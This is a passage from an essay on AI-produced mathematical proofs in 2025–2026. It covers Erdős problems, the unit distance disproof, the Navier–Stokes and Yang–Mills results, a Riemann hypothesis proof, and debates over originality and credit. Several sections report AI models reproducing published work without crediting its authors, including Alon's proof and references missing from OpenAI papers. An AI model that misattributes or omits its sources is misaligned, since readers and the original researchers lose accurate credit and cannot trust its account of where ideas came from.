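where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of the prime p. These probabilities always add up to 1. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 with probability 28% (dividing by 2), to 3 with probability 28% (dividing by 4) and to 4 with probability 44% (dividing by 3). Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can meet a primitive set at most once, and its chances of meeting the individual members can't add up to more than 1. The researchers show how to set up such chains so that they pass through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The score of a primitive set of large numbers is then at most slightly more than 1.

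Earlier researchers had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The von Mangoldt function is a standard tool in the study of primes, but Alexeev and colleagues say researchers seem to have overlooked this use of it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. The method also settled a second conjecture from 1966, gave a shorter proof of a theorem Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis, and resolved a revised version of another well-known conjecture in the area. Someone else used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions.

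Specialists were impressed, with reservations. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He added that the problem may have been easier than expected, and that it was too early to judge the method's long-term importance. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Both men co-wrote the follow-up paper, so they have some stake in its importance. Daniel Litt, who was not a co-author, called the result "reasonably interesting", and he hadn't thought that of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

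The people who made the proof usable deserve part of the credit. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. The link with probability was only implicit in it. But the model made the decisive choice to use this function on this problem. Its proof is original by the standard specialists apply to one another's work, because it combined familiar material in a way that they had missed for decades and have since built on.

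### How many of the solutions are new

Tao maintains a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, the list showed that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Few of these were solved with new mathematics by AI alone. Feng and colleagues counted eight such solutions that month, plus two partial ones, while Scientific American mentioned "at least two". The counts probably differ because the two sources allowed different degrees of similarity to earlier work and of human help.

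Bloom judges that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, that people had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt similarly compared the open problems AI had solved to the easier or medium-difficulty questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had found some of the apparently new solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

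This also explains why AI results so often turn out to be already known, which in Feng and colleagues' experience rarely happens with human results. A mathematician who proves something this small usually has no reason to announce it. When an AI produces the same proof, it attracts attention, and people then look for earlier proofs.

Bloom makes an exception for #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183. Adamczewski and Bloom describe all three as famous problems with a long record of papers and partial results, and call AI's solution of them a watershed. What was true of most early successes therefore can't be assumed of the hardest problems AI has solved since.

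### The failures nobody counts

Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not". If an AI has solved ten open problems, readers can't tell whether it tried 20 or 2,000. That number matters to anyone deciding whether to trust its next answer.

Failed attempts are hardest to count for solutions from the public. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using ordinary chatbots. Price solved #1196 with one prompt, but he had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT as a pastime, and nobody has counted how many of his or other people's prompts failed.

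Even when a company reports how many problems its system has solved, the total needs careful reading. In May 2026 a second Google DeepMind team reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that its best system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine successes covered only seven problems. Four of these were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two remain open because the system had settled only some parts or a variant.

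If each attempt cost $300, all 353 cost about $106,000. Counting the failures, that is nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. This may still be cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but it doesn't include the work of checking what the results mean.

Feng and colleagues, who published their full figures on Tao's advice, make the same complaint about claims that AI accelerates science. Such claims usually rest on cases where AI reached a result faster than a person would have, and leave out the hours people spend on wrong proofs, subtle errors and searching for earlier versions of correct proofs. In Feng and colleagues' own sweep, people had to grade 200 answers to obtain 13 useful ones.

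Unreported failures don't cast doubt on a correct proof, and the solution to #1196 would be just as original if it had taken a thousand attempts. But we can't calculate a success rate from announcements, and even testing a system on every problem in a list gives a rate only for that system on that list. The December 2025 figures are weak evidence of how well the models of a year later would perform, or of how well AI would do on the 68 harder conjectures that Bloom later chose as a benchmark.

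### What a lost solution is worth

After the October 2025 episode, Bloom wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". There is a good case that he was right, and that people undervalued these finds because they had first heard them described as greater achievements.

A solution that nobody can find does little good, because nobody can build on it and it doesn't stop a student from spending months on the same question, as Sawhney could have done with #490. Finding it recovers most of the value of the original proof, with a tiny fraction of the effort of proving it again. It also gives the author credit, sometimes for a problem they didn't know they had solved. The match is easy to check, since a mathematician only has to read the paper and confirm that it answers the question.

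Many of these solutions were lost because they didn't matter much, but the skill that recovers an obscure paper also helps with current research. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Gowers describes asking the model whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. In 22 seconds it gave him a proof based on a known lemma he hadn't heard of, which he estimated saved him one to three hours. The set turned out not to fit his purpose, but the lemma was real and he could look it up.

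Searching also makes later claims of originality easier to test. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting failed searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call these reports "soft certificates" that a solution probably isn't in print. They are soft because a model, like a person, can miss a remark in an old paper or a result stated in another field's vocabulary. Still, a problem for which several good searches have found no solution is a better test of an AI than one that is only labelled "open".

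Bloom had hoped from the start that clearing away the forgotten and easy problems would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI has done much of that clearing, partly by solving problems and partly by finding existing solutions. The usefulness of this search depends on the system naming its source. GPT-5 pointed to the solution of #339, which restored credit to its original authors. But it also gave Alon's proof without naming him, and two researchers briefly believed that they and GPT-5 had found it.

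## What experts found in the major AI proofs of 2026

None of the major results that AI systems proved between May and November 2026 had a published solution. Specialists have read some of the proofs closely enough to identify which ideas came from other people and which steps they hadn't seen before.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős's best arrangement for getting many pairs of points exactly one unit apart was a square grid. The distance √65, for example, occurs often in a grid, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all those distances into 1. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so n points can have about

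n^(1 + c/log log n)

such pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that it must do so for every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and nine of them published a simplified version with comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the grid points belong to the number system made up of all a + bi with whole a and b. The model used much larger systems, made by adding the roots of other polynomials. A number in such a system has a position in each of f planes, where f grows with the size of the system. The proof collects the numbers that lie within a fixed radius in all f planes,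 then keeps only their positions in one plane. Some numbers in the system are at distance 1 from zero in every plane. Adding one of these to a point that isn't too near the edge gives another point of the set, exactly one unit away.

Suppose this produces at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, where B is larger than A and neither changes as f grows. For n points, the number of pairs is then at least n^(log B / log A). If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02 for every f. In the nine mathematicians' worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to 1.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

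Most of the proof's components were already in print. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build arbitrarily large number systems that stay manageable in the sense the proof requires. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had refined the construction so that chosen primes split into as many factors as possible. The method of finding many numbers at distance 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was letting the system grow without limit. Researchers had done that for codes and sphere packings, but those problems already involve many dimensions, while this one is about points in a plane.

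Sawin explains why people were unlikely to try varying the number system. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid keeps one system fixed and takes more and more of its points. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every system, so the choice appears not to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

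The nine agree that the result is impressive but differ on how original it is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the proof was a counterexample, and even less so when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction. He attributes the success to patience and wide technical knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, though she adds that nobody had a reason to. Her claim can't be tested now that they have all read the proof. Tsimerman warns that it's always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

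Gowers suggested a way to make such judgements more exact. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert needs to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

since someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance proof, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. That is a choice between two options, nominally one bit, but Gowers counts it as more because experts thought a counterexample unlikely. If they gave it a 5% chance, for instance, the hint would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Further hints are to generalise Erdős's grid and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than for Guth and Katz's proof about the number of different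 distances among n points. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

OpenAI is the paper's only listed author (Computational Complexity, 2026), although Lijie Chen ran the model and Sawhney and Sellke checked the result. Wood objects that the paper doesn't properly reference closely related work. She writes that if a human author had left out those references, readers would assume the author didn't know the work, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work. He asks whether the three had imagined that an AI might derive headline results from their papers, possibly with large financial consequences.

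The model used a weaker form of their argument and doesn't seem to have taken their strongest theorem directly. It therefore had to balance two quantities against each other, a step Alon and colleagues call unnecessarily subtle because the published theorem avoids it. A model inserting a stored result would probably have used the theorem that made the proof easier. It seems more likely that the model had learned the technique and worked out the version it needed.

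### OpenAI's ten results of August

In May, OpenAI relied on mathematicians to check the argument. Its ten results of early August came with Lean proofs, so specialists no longer had to read a proof to find out whether it was correct.

One of the ten concerns colouring the links between n points, where every pair is linked and each link gets one of k colours. The Ramsey number R(3,3,…,3), with k threes, is the smallest n for which some triangle must have all its sides the same colour. It is 3 for one colour, 6 for two and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than any exponential, meaning that for any number c, it exceeds c^k once k is large enough.

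Gowers had once worked on the equivalent question of how few triangle-free networks can cover all the links among n points. Dividing the points into two groups and linking only across the divide gives a triangle-free network. Repeating this within each group covers all the links with about log₂ n networks, or 20 for a million points. Dividing into five groups each time takes slightly fewer networks. If the groups are arranged in a ring, one network can join neighbouring groups and a second can join the rest, so 2 log₅ n networks are enough, or 18 for a million points. The new theorem means that for large n the number needed is a vanishing fraction of log n.

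Gowers had looked for better coverings of this kind, so he weakly expected the answer, though others believed that growth was only exponential. His essay discusses what kind of problem this was but doesn't trace the ideas in the model's proof.

Another of the ten was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a system of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had published several proposals for constructing a non-sofic group, and Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed that all groups are sofic.

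The mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun allege that their ChatGPT discussions of the problem contributed to OpenAI's proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI in science, cites a post that repeats Thom's account. Similarities between their arguments and the proof wouldn't be enough to prove the allegation, because the model and the two specialists could all have followed one of the published proposals.

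The most detailed reading is of a proof that appears to be from the same batch. It is about quantum parallel repetition, the question of how players' chances change when they play many copies of a game at once while sharing entangled particles. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that the proof starts where his own paper on the problem stopped, and that it gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". The proof therefore recombines existing knowledge, though perhaps no one person had all of it.

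Yuen found the accompanying explanation opaque because it presents the key construction without motivating it. He thought that checking the calculations might take him an afternoon, and that he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried the approach or what else it could prove.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

Two announcements about the equations of fluid motion followed within a day of each other in September. The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density can be written as

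∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The Euler equations are the same with ν = 0. The famous question is whether motion that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that some part of the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

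The official statement of the problem allows a blow-up driven by an outside force, as long as the force is smooth. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem because they assumed it made no difference. But it gives a solver considerable freedom. The solver can choose any motion and find the force it would need by moving every other term to one side of the equation. It is therefore easy to describe a motion that blows up, but hard to make the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

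Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the Clay conditions.

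Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year on this approach with the help of several companies' models. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a Lean check followed a week later. When he announced the result, Buckmaster credited the older pair and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for their work. He criticized the writing, calling the first AI-generated proof the most horrendous he had ever read and saying that one of the papers they released could "only be described as AI slop".

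OpenAI announced the next morning that its agents had found a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its energy stays finite. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

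OpenAI gave each version of the problem to separate groups of agents, so the agents didn't have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. In effect, OpenAI used computing power in place of Gowers's first hint. Another OpenAI system, Codex, then gathered the most useful findings from each group, and the company used them to prompt other groups. The agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet, so they may have read papers during the search as well as in training.

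Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that each team's new step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither of them, although mathematicians would normally look for such credit in the technical paper. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that the technical paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

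OpenAI also reported that nearly 100 agents had found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. Without a force to absorb whatever doesn't cancel, the older method can't work unchanged. This result may therefore be more original than the one for the prize-winning version of the problem, but the experts quoted in Quanta don't discuss it separately.

### The dispute over unpublished work

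OpenAI said it started on the Millennium problems on 1 September because of rumours that someone had solved two of them. It later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had in fact solved the Euler problem. Buckmaster suggested, without claiming to know, that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done using the company's products.

He also alleged that in a call on 6 September, Bubeck proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, without Alpöge. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take credit from Alpöge and has apologised for one remark. TNW had not verified either side's account of the private conversations.

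In its reply, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule this out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, and it recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

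If the proofs differ as much as OpenAI says, that is good evidence against copying. It is weaker evidence that the pair's work didn't help at all, because the most useful information might have been that forcing was a promising route. That hint is only a few bits of information and need not show in the finished proof. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful, since it makes a long search look more worthwhile. Only the company has the records that would settle the question, which are those of what the models trained on and what people told them.

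### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

The physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the first theory of this type in 1954, and much of particle physics now relies on theories developed from it. Physicists calculate with the quantum version very successfully, but nobody had proved it mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI announced such a proof in October for the pure theory, which contains force-carrying particles but no matter. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum positive energy for anything other than empty space.

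OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. They first had to check that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A computer had confirmed the proof, but it took experts to notice that the theorem fell short of the announcement. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

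The committee wrote in its statement that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but didn't name that work or say how much of the construction comes from it. An outsider can therefore tell that the proof built on existing research, but not how much of the proof is new.

OpenAI appointed an outside team for each of its three October announcements, partly to check which earlier work the proofs cited, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The check is sensible because a model's own references can't be trusted, but it leaves the earlier researchers waiting for credit until someone has read the proof, which in this case runs to 1,147 pages. Physicists have been less excited than that length might suggest, because many think the result confirms what they already assumed, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu.

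### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. For x equal to a trillion, √x log x is about 28 million, while the number of primes up to x is about 38 billion.

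On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library declared full confidence in it. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) lists explaining the argument as a separate challenge. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), some mathematicians complained that the release was rushed and the manuscript hard to follow.

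These accounts discuss whether the proof is correct and readable, but not where its ideas came from, so they don't show whether it combines known methods in a new way or introduces a new method. The problem's fame doesn't settle this either, since the unit distance conjecture was also famous and a fairly short combination of existing tools was enough to resolve it.

A month before the announcement, Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, had imagined a machine certifying the Riemann hypothesis. He pointed out that nobody doubted the hypothesis was true. A certificate would turn thousands of theorems that assume it into unconditional ones, but mathematicians would still want to know why it holds. If the 17 million lines contain a new idea, others can use it only after someone extracts it.

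### Gowers on which problems models solve

In August, Gowers tried to explain why almost all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. He rejected the idea that models have a particular talent for finding counterexamples.

It is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two ways of measuring length that differ about as much as any two can. Both statements have the logical form "there is a constant such that, for every n in a certain range, objects with a certain property exist." Yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example.

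Proving almost anything also involves searching for objects. To show that every object with property P has property Q, one may look for an intermediate property R that follows from P and implies Q. General skill at existence questions should therefore help with proving theorems.

Gowers prefers an explanation based on two more obvious strengths. Models know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many ideas that fail. They should do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. This approach suits some ways of finding examples, such as going through a stock of standard ones or choosing an object at random. It is less suited to cases where a mathematician leaves the object unspecified, works out a condition it must satisfy, narrows the choice and repeats. That method requires a sense of whether one is making progress,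 which Gowers calls "nose".

A hypothetical example shows why this might matter. If a proof takes five steps and each offers ten plausible options, a computer can try all 100,000 routes. With 20 such steps there are 10²⁰ routes, but a mathematician whose judgement reliably cuts the options to two at each step has about a million left.

Gowers suspects that published mathematics is poor training for this skill, because models train mostly on tidy proofs with the dead ends removed. He also points out that a system with cheap computing power has less need to learn which routes to avoid. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

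The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, fits Gowers's account well. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) describes the counterexample as hard to find among many possibilities but quick to check. The results that came after Gowers's essay are more varied.

| Later result | Month | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | September | Example |
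| Existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory | October | Example |
| Failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which set a limit on how fast programs can solve certain logic puzzles | October | Counterexample |
| Local smoothing conjecture, about the average behaviour of waves | October | Theorem |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Theorem |

The pattern that Gowers set out to explain has therefore weakened, because the last two results are among the most important on the list and neither is an example. This is further evidence against the idea that AI has a special talent for counterexamples. It doesn't refute Gowers's own explanation, which also allows for theorems. The Navier–Stokes proof supports that explanation, because a very large search completed a method that people had already developed.

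Gowers's explanation is hard to refute, though, because after any success one can say that there were fewer routes to search than people had thought. He partly deals with this by saying that he would change his mind if he saw a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The method used there was utterly unlike anything he had considered, it easily beat all the previous bounds, and other mathematicians rushed to see what else it could do. According to the published expert accounts, the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet this standard, because its central method was already known. The Riemann proof might, but nobody can tell until mathematicians understand it.

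### Judging originality from a finished proof

Specialists are good at finding what a proof has in common with earlier work. Between them, the nine readers of the unit distance proof traced its main ingredients to particular papers and identified the step that had discouraged others. Failing to find an earlier version of a step does less to prove that the step is new, as with the literature searches for Erdős's problems. Yuen could tell that techniques from operator theory were probably familiar to people in that field, but a reader without that background might have thought they were new.

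A match with an earlier paper doesn't establish that the model used it, but the model's written reasoning can help answer that question. In the unit distance case, the model considered whether enormous algebraic complexity might be a source of counterexamples and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar reports that it tried ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. This looks more like searching for an answer than reciting one. But Gowers cautions that much of a model's thinking may not appear in the steps it writes down. Written records can also be too long to check. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, far too many for anyone to read.

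The unit distance proof is original by the same standard as the solution to Erdős problem #1196. Its combination of ideas was new, and specialists who knew the individual ideas had missed the combination or dismissed it. The missing references are a fault in the paper, but the combination was still new.

Experts have more trouble judging how hard a step was to find, because they already know the answer. Gowers's hints suggest a fairer test. Before a company releases a proof, someone could give specialists one hint at a time and record when they find the rest. To learn how much models depend on the literature, Gowers proposes testing weaker models that have had limited exposure to published mathematics. Researchers would give them a carefully designed set of problems and see which kinds they could still solve.

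## The argument over what original problem-solving is now worth

A mathematician who publishes a proof lets anyone read and use it for free. In return, the first person to publish a result gets the credit, which leads to jobs, grants and prizes. One reason to reward whoever came first, according to Spielman (2026) in *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, is that their work was probably independent of anything that came later.

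In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis describes an unwritten rule behind this bargain. Mathematicians create much of their value by inventing concepts, but their careers depend on theorems, which are easier to judge objectively. The rule worked because a hard theorem usually required a new concept. Bessis made his name by solving the K(π,1) conjecture, a classical problem. He thinks his better work was the definitions that made the solution possible, which appeared in a preprint he never submitted to a journal.

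Models trained on published work strain this bargain. They can give a stranger an author's idea without naming the author, and help the stranger finish the author's next project before the author does.

### The risk of sharing an idea

Researchers also share unfinished ideas because colleagues may spot a mistake or supply a missing step. In posts in September 2026, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems began with such rumours. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

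Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that being first is worth 100 to a researcher and that colleagues' help is worth 20. If the researcher keeps quiet, the chance of being beaten is 10%, so silence is worth 90. If sharing raises that chance to 20%, sharing is worth 80 + 20 = 100 and is the better choice. But if AI raises the chance after sharing to 60%, sharing is worth only 40 + 20 = 60, and silence wins. In general, sharing pays when

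value of help > value of being first × (risk if shared − risk if silent)

The table adds three variations.

| Situation | Risk if silent | Risk if shared | Value of silence | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 20% | 90 | 100 |
| AI helps rivals follow up a shared idea | 10% | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| AI also helps rivals who have heard nothing | 45% | 60% | 55 | 60 |
| AI replaces most of the colleagues' help, now worth 5 | 10% | 20% | 90 | 85 |
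| AI helps rivals follow up, but being first is worth only 30 | 10% | 60% | 27 | 32 |

The third row resembles a famous problem on a public list. Companies work through such lists anyway, so keeping quiet offers little protection. The case for secrecy is stronger when a researcher has a new question or an unexpected approach, which rivals wouldn't have thought of. In the fourth row, secrecy is the better choice even though rivals are no faster, because the researcher can ask a model instead of a colleague. The last row supports giving less credit for being first, as both Tao and Spielman want. With these numbers, sharing becomes the better choice again once being first is worth less than 40.

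The Oxford mathematician András Juhász replies that scooping is nothing new. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says he has always thought twice before discussing his ideas, because some people take them for themselves. Others forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard, which he compares to a model having the conversation in its training data. He doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes. He corrects an idealised picture of the past but doesn't address Tao's main point that AI has increased the risk of being scooped.

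Losing an idea can also do more harm to a doctoral student, whose whole thesis may depend on it, than to a professor with ten projects. Buckmaster argues that established mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and to recognise their contributions.

### Whether good problems can run out

Tao (2026) also argues that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent unlimited unsolved problems, such as finding a particular far-off digit of π, but a good problem has to be hard enough to teach something, easy enough for known techniques to make some headway, and connected to other questions. He compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. He adds that good problems are now harder to identify because nobody knows the boundary between what AI can and can't solve. Companies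 make this harder to know by not publishing their failures.

Juhász expects the opposite. Most solved problems, he says, lead to deeper questions, and this will now happen faster.

Bessis approaches the disagreement through what he calls the "Overhang", the value that mathematicians could obtain just by connecting results already in print. For example, one person states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves it. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred articles, less than 0.1% of the literature, so many such connections go unnoticed. Bessis once found that his most creative idea was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed this early on and beaten him to the result.

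In his account, the person who makes the connection usually adds new concepts and problems, which replenishes the supply. Whether AI uses up good problems therefore depends on whether its proofs provide ideas that people can use. The solution to Erdős problem #1196 provided such ideas, but only after specialists had rewritten the argument, and a proof that nobody studies removes a problem while adding little. Tao's shortage is still a prediction, and testing it would require tracking how many good new questions appear as AI solves the old ones.

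Bessis thinks that most published research connects existing results in this way, and that part of its purpose is to keep researchers in practice. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans suggests that people could preserve that benefit by working on solved problems as if they were still open. He concedes that most people lack the self-control to do this without the extra incentive of a prize. A student who managed it could learn just as much, but would have no new theorem to show an employer.

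Some students have already lost motivation. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a student came to the office hours of Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, and asked for "some therapy" (Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*). Another no longer felt like making an effort, because models could do everything from a prompt. This evidence is only anecdotal, but both students felt discouraged without competing for a prize.

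### Solutions that nobody writes up properly

Spielman reports that people now use AI agents to collect conjectures from the web, pass them to other agents and post whatever those agents produce. A wrong solution can mislead readers into thinking the problem is solved. Readers who doubt the solution may still feel they have to find the error before publishing their own proof.

Publishing a correct but badly written solution can discourage people from writing a better one. A clear explanation takes a lot of work, and most people write one only if they expect some credit. Once the poor version is public, they can no longer claim to have solved the problem, and they can't tell how many others are already improving the text.

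Bessis has seen this happen without AI. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and he never wrote out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would pick it up, but he now believes that by claiming the result he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

Bessis sees the same effect in a dispute over Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, work that won her a Fields Medal. The community around Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had a multi-year project to write her proofs in Lean. By Bessis's account, the company Math Inc drew on that project's insights, went silent, and then announced that its software had finished the formalization. The 200,000 lines of code it produced are hard to build on because they lack the general definitions and reusable parts that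 a library needs. But Math Inc already had the credit for being first, so there was little reward left for cleaning up the code.

Good write-ups still appear, such as the one for problem #1196. Within two weeks, people using AI solved three problems that Spielman had hoped to work on, and he says they explained the results carefully. The incentive to explain results well probably remains for important results and disappears first for those of moderate interest.

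Spielman would reward people for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. He compares some AI successes to winning a lottery. Suppose 50 people each give a model the same conjecture once, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting a proof. Even without the winner, there was a 92% chance that at least one of the other 49 would get a proof, so the winner added little. Spielman admits that nobody can measure this difference in practice, and that authors may understate how much AI did.

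He once thought that AI companies with more proofs than anyone has time to read should post them all, but he now prefers that they offer each important solution to an expert, who would write it up and be its author. This would restore the reward for explaining a result, but other researchers could spend months on a problem that a company had already solved but not published.

### Work that returns without its author's name

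Sixteen scholars wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) after a conference in Leiden. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. One of the values of mathematics it lists is that results have specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. Models threaten this value because they often return published work without properly citing it.

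There is good evidence that AI models often fail to credit the work they draw on. First Proof's referees often found citations missing or wrong, and GPT-5 reproduced Noga Alon's proof without crediting him. A paper could help thousands of people through a model without gaining any citations, which are one of the things departments count when they evaluate researchers.

The declaration calls for companies to train models on mathematicians' work only with consent, and for publishing agreements to let authors opt out. This would give authors some bargaining power, but it would do less to restore credit. An author who opts out can't remove a theorem from the textbooks, lectures and forum posts that retell it. Consent also wouldn't make a model cite the papers it did learn from.

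The declaration also warns that universities may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Researchers who lack access to the best systems, or who object to the companies behind them, would then be at a disadvantage. Problems might also attract attention because AI can solve them, even when experts don't consider them important.

Juhász agrees that proper attribution matters, but wants to keep it separate from complaints about competition. He thinks mathematicians overstate how well they treated one another before AI. That is a fair criticism of some of the press coverage. But readers can ask a person who omits a source where the idea came from, whereas a model may have no record of it.

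### When a solution no longer implies understanding

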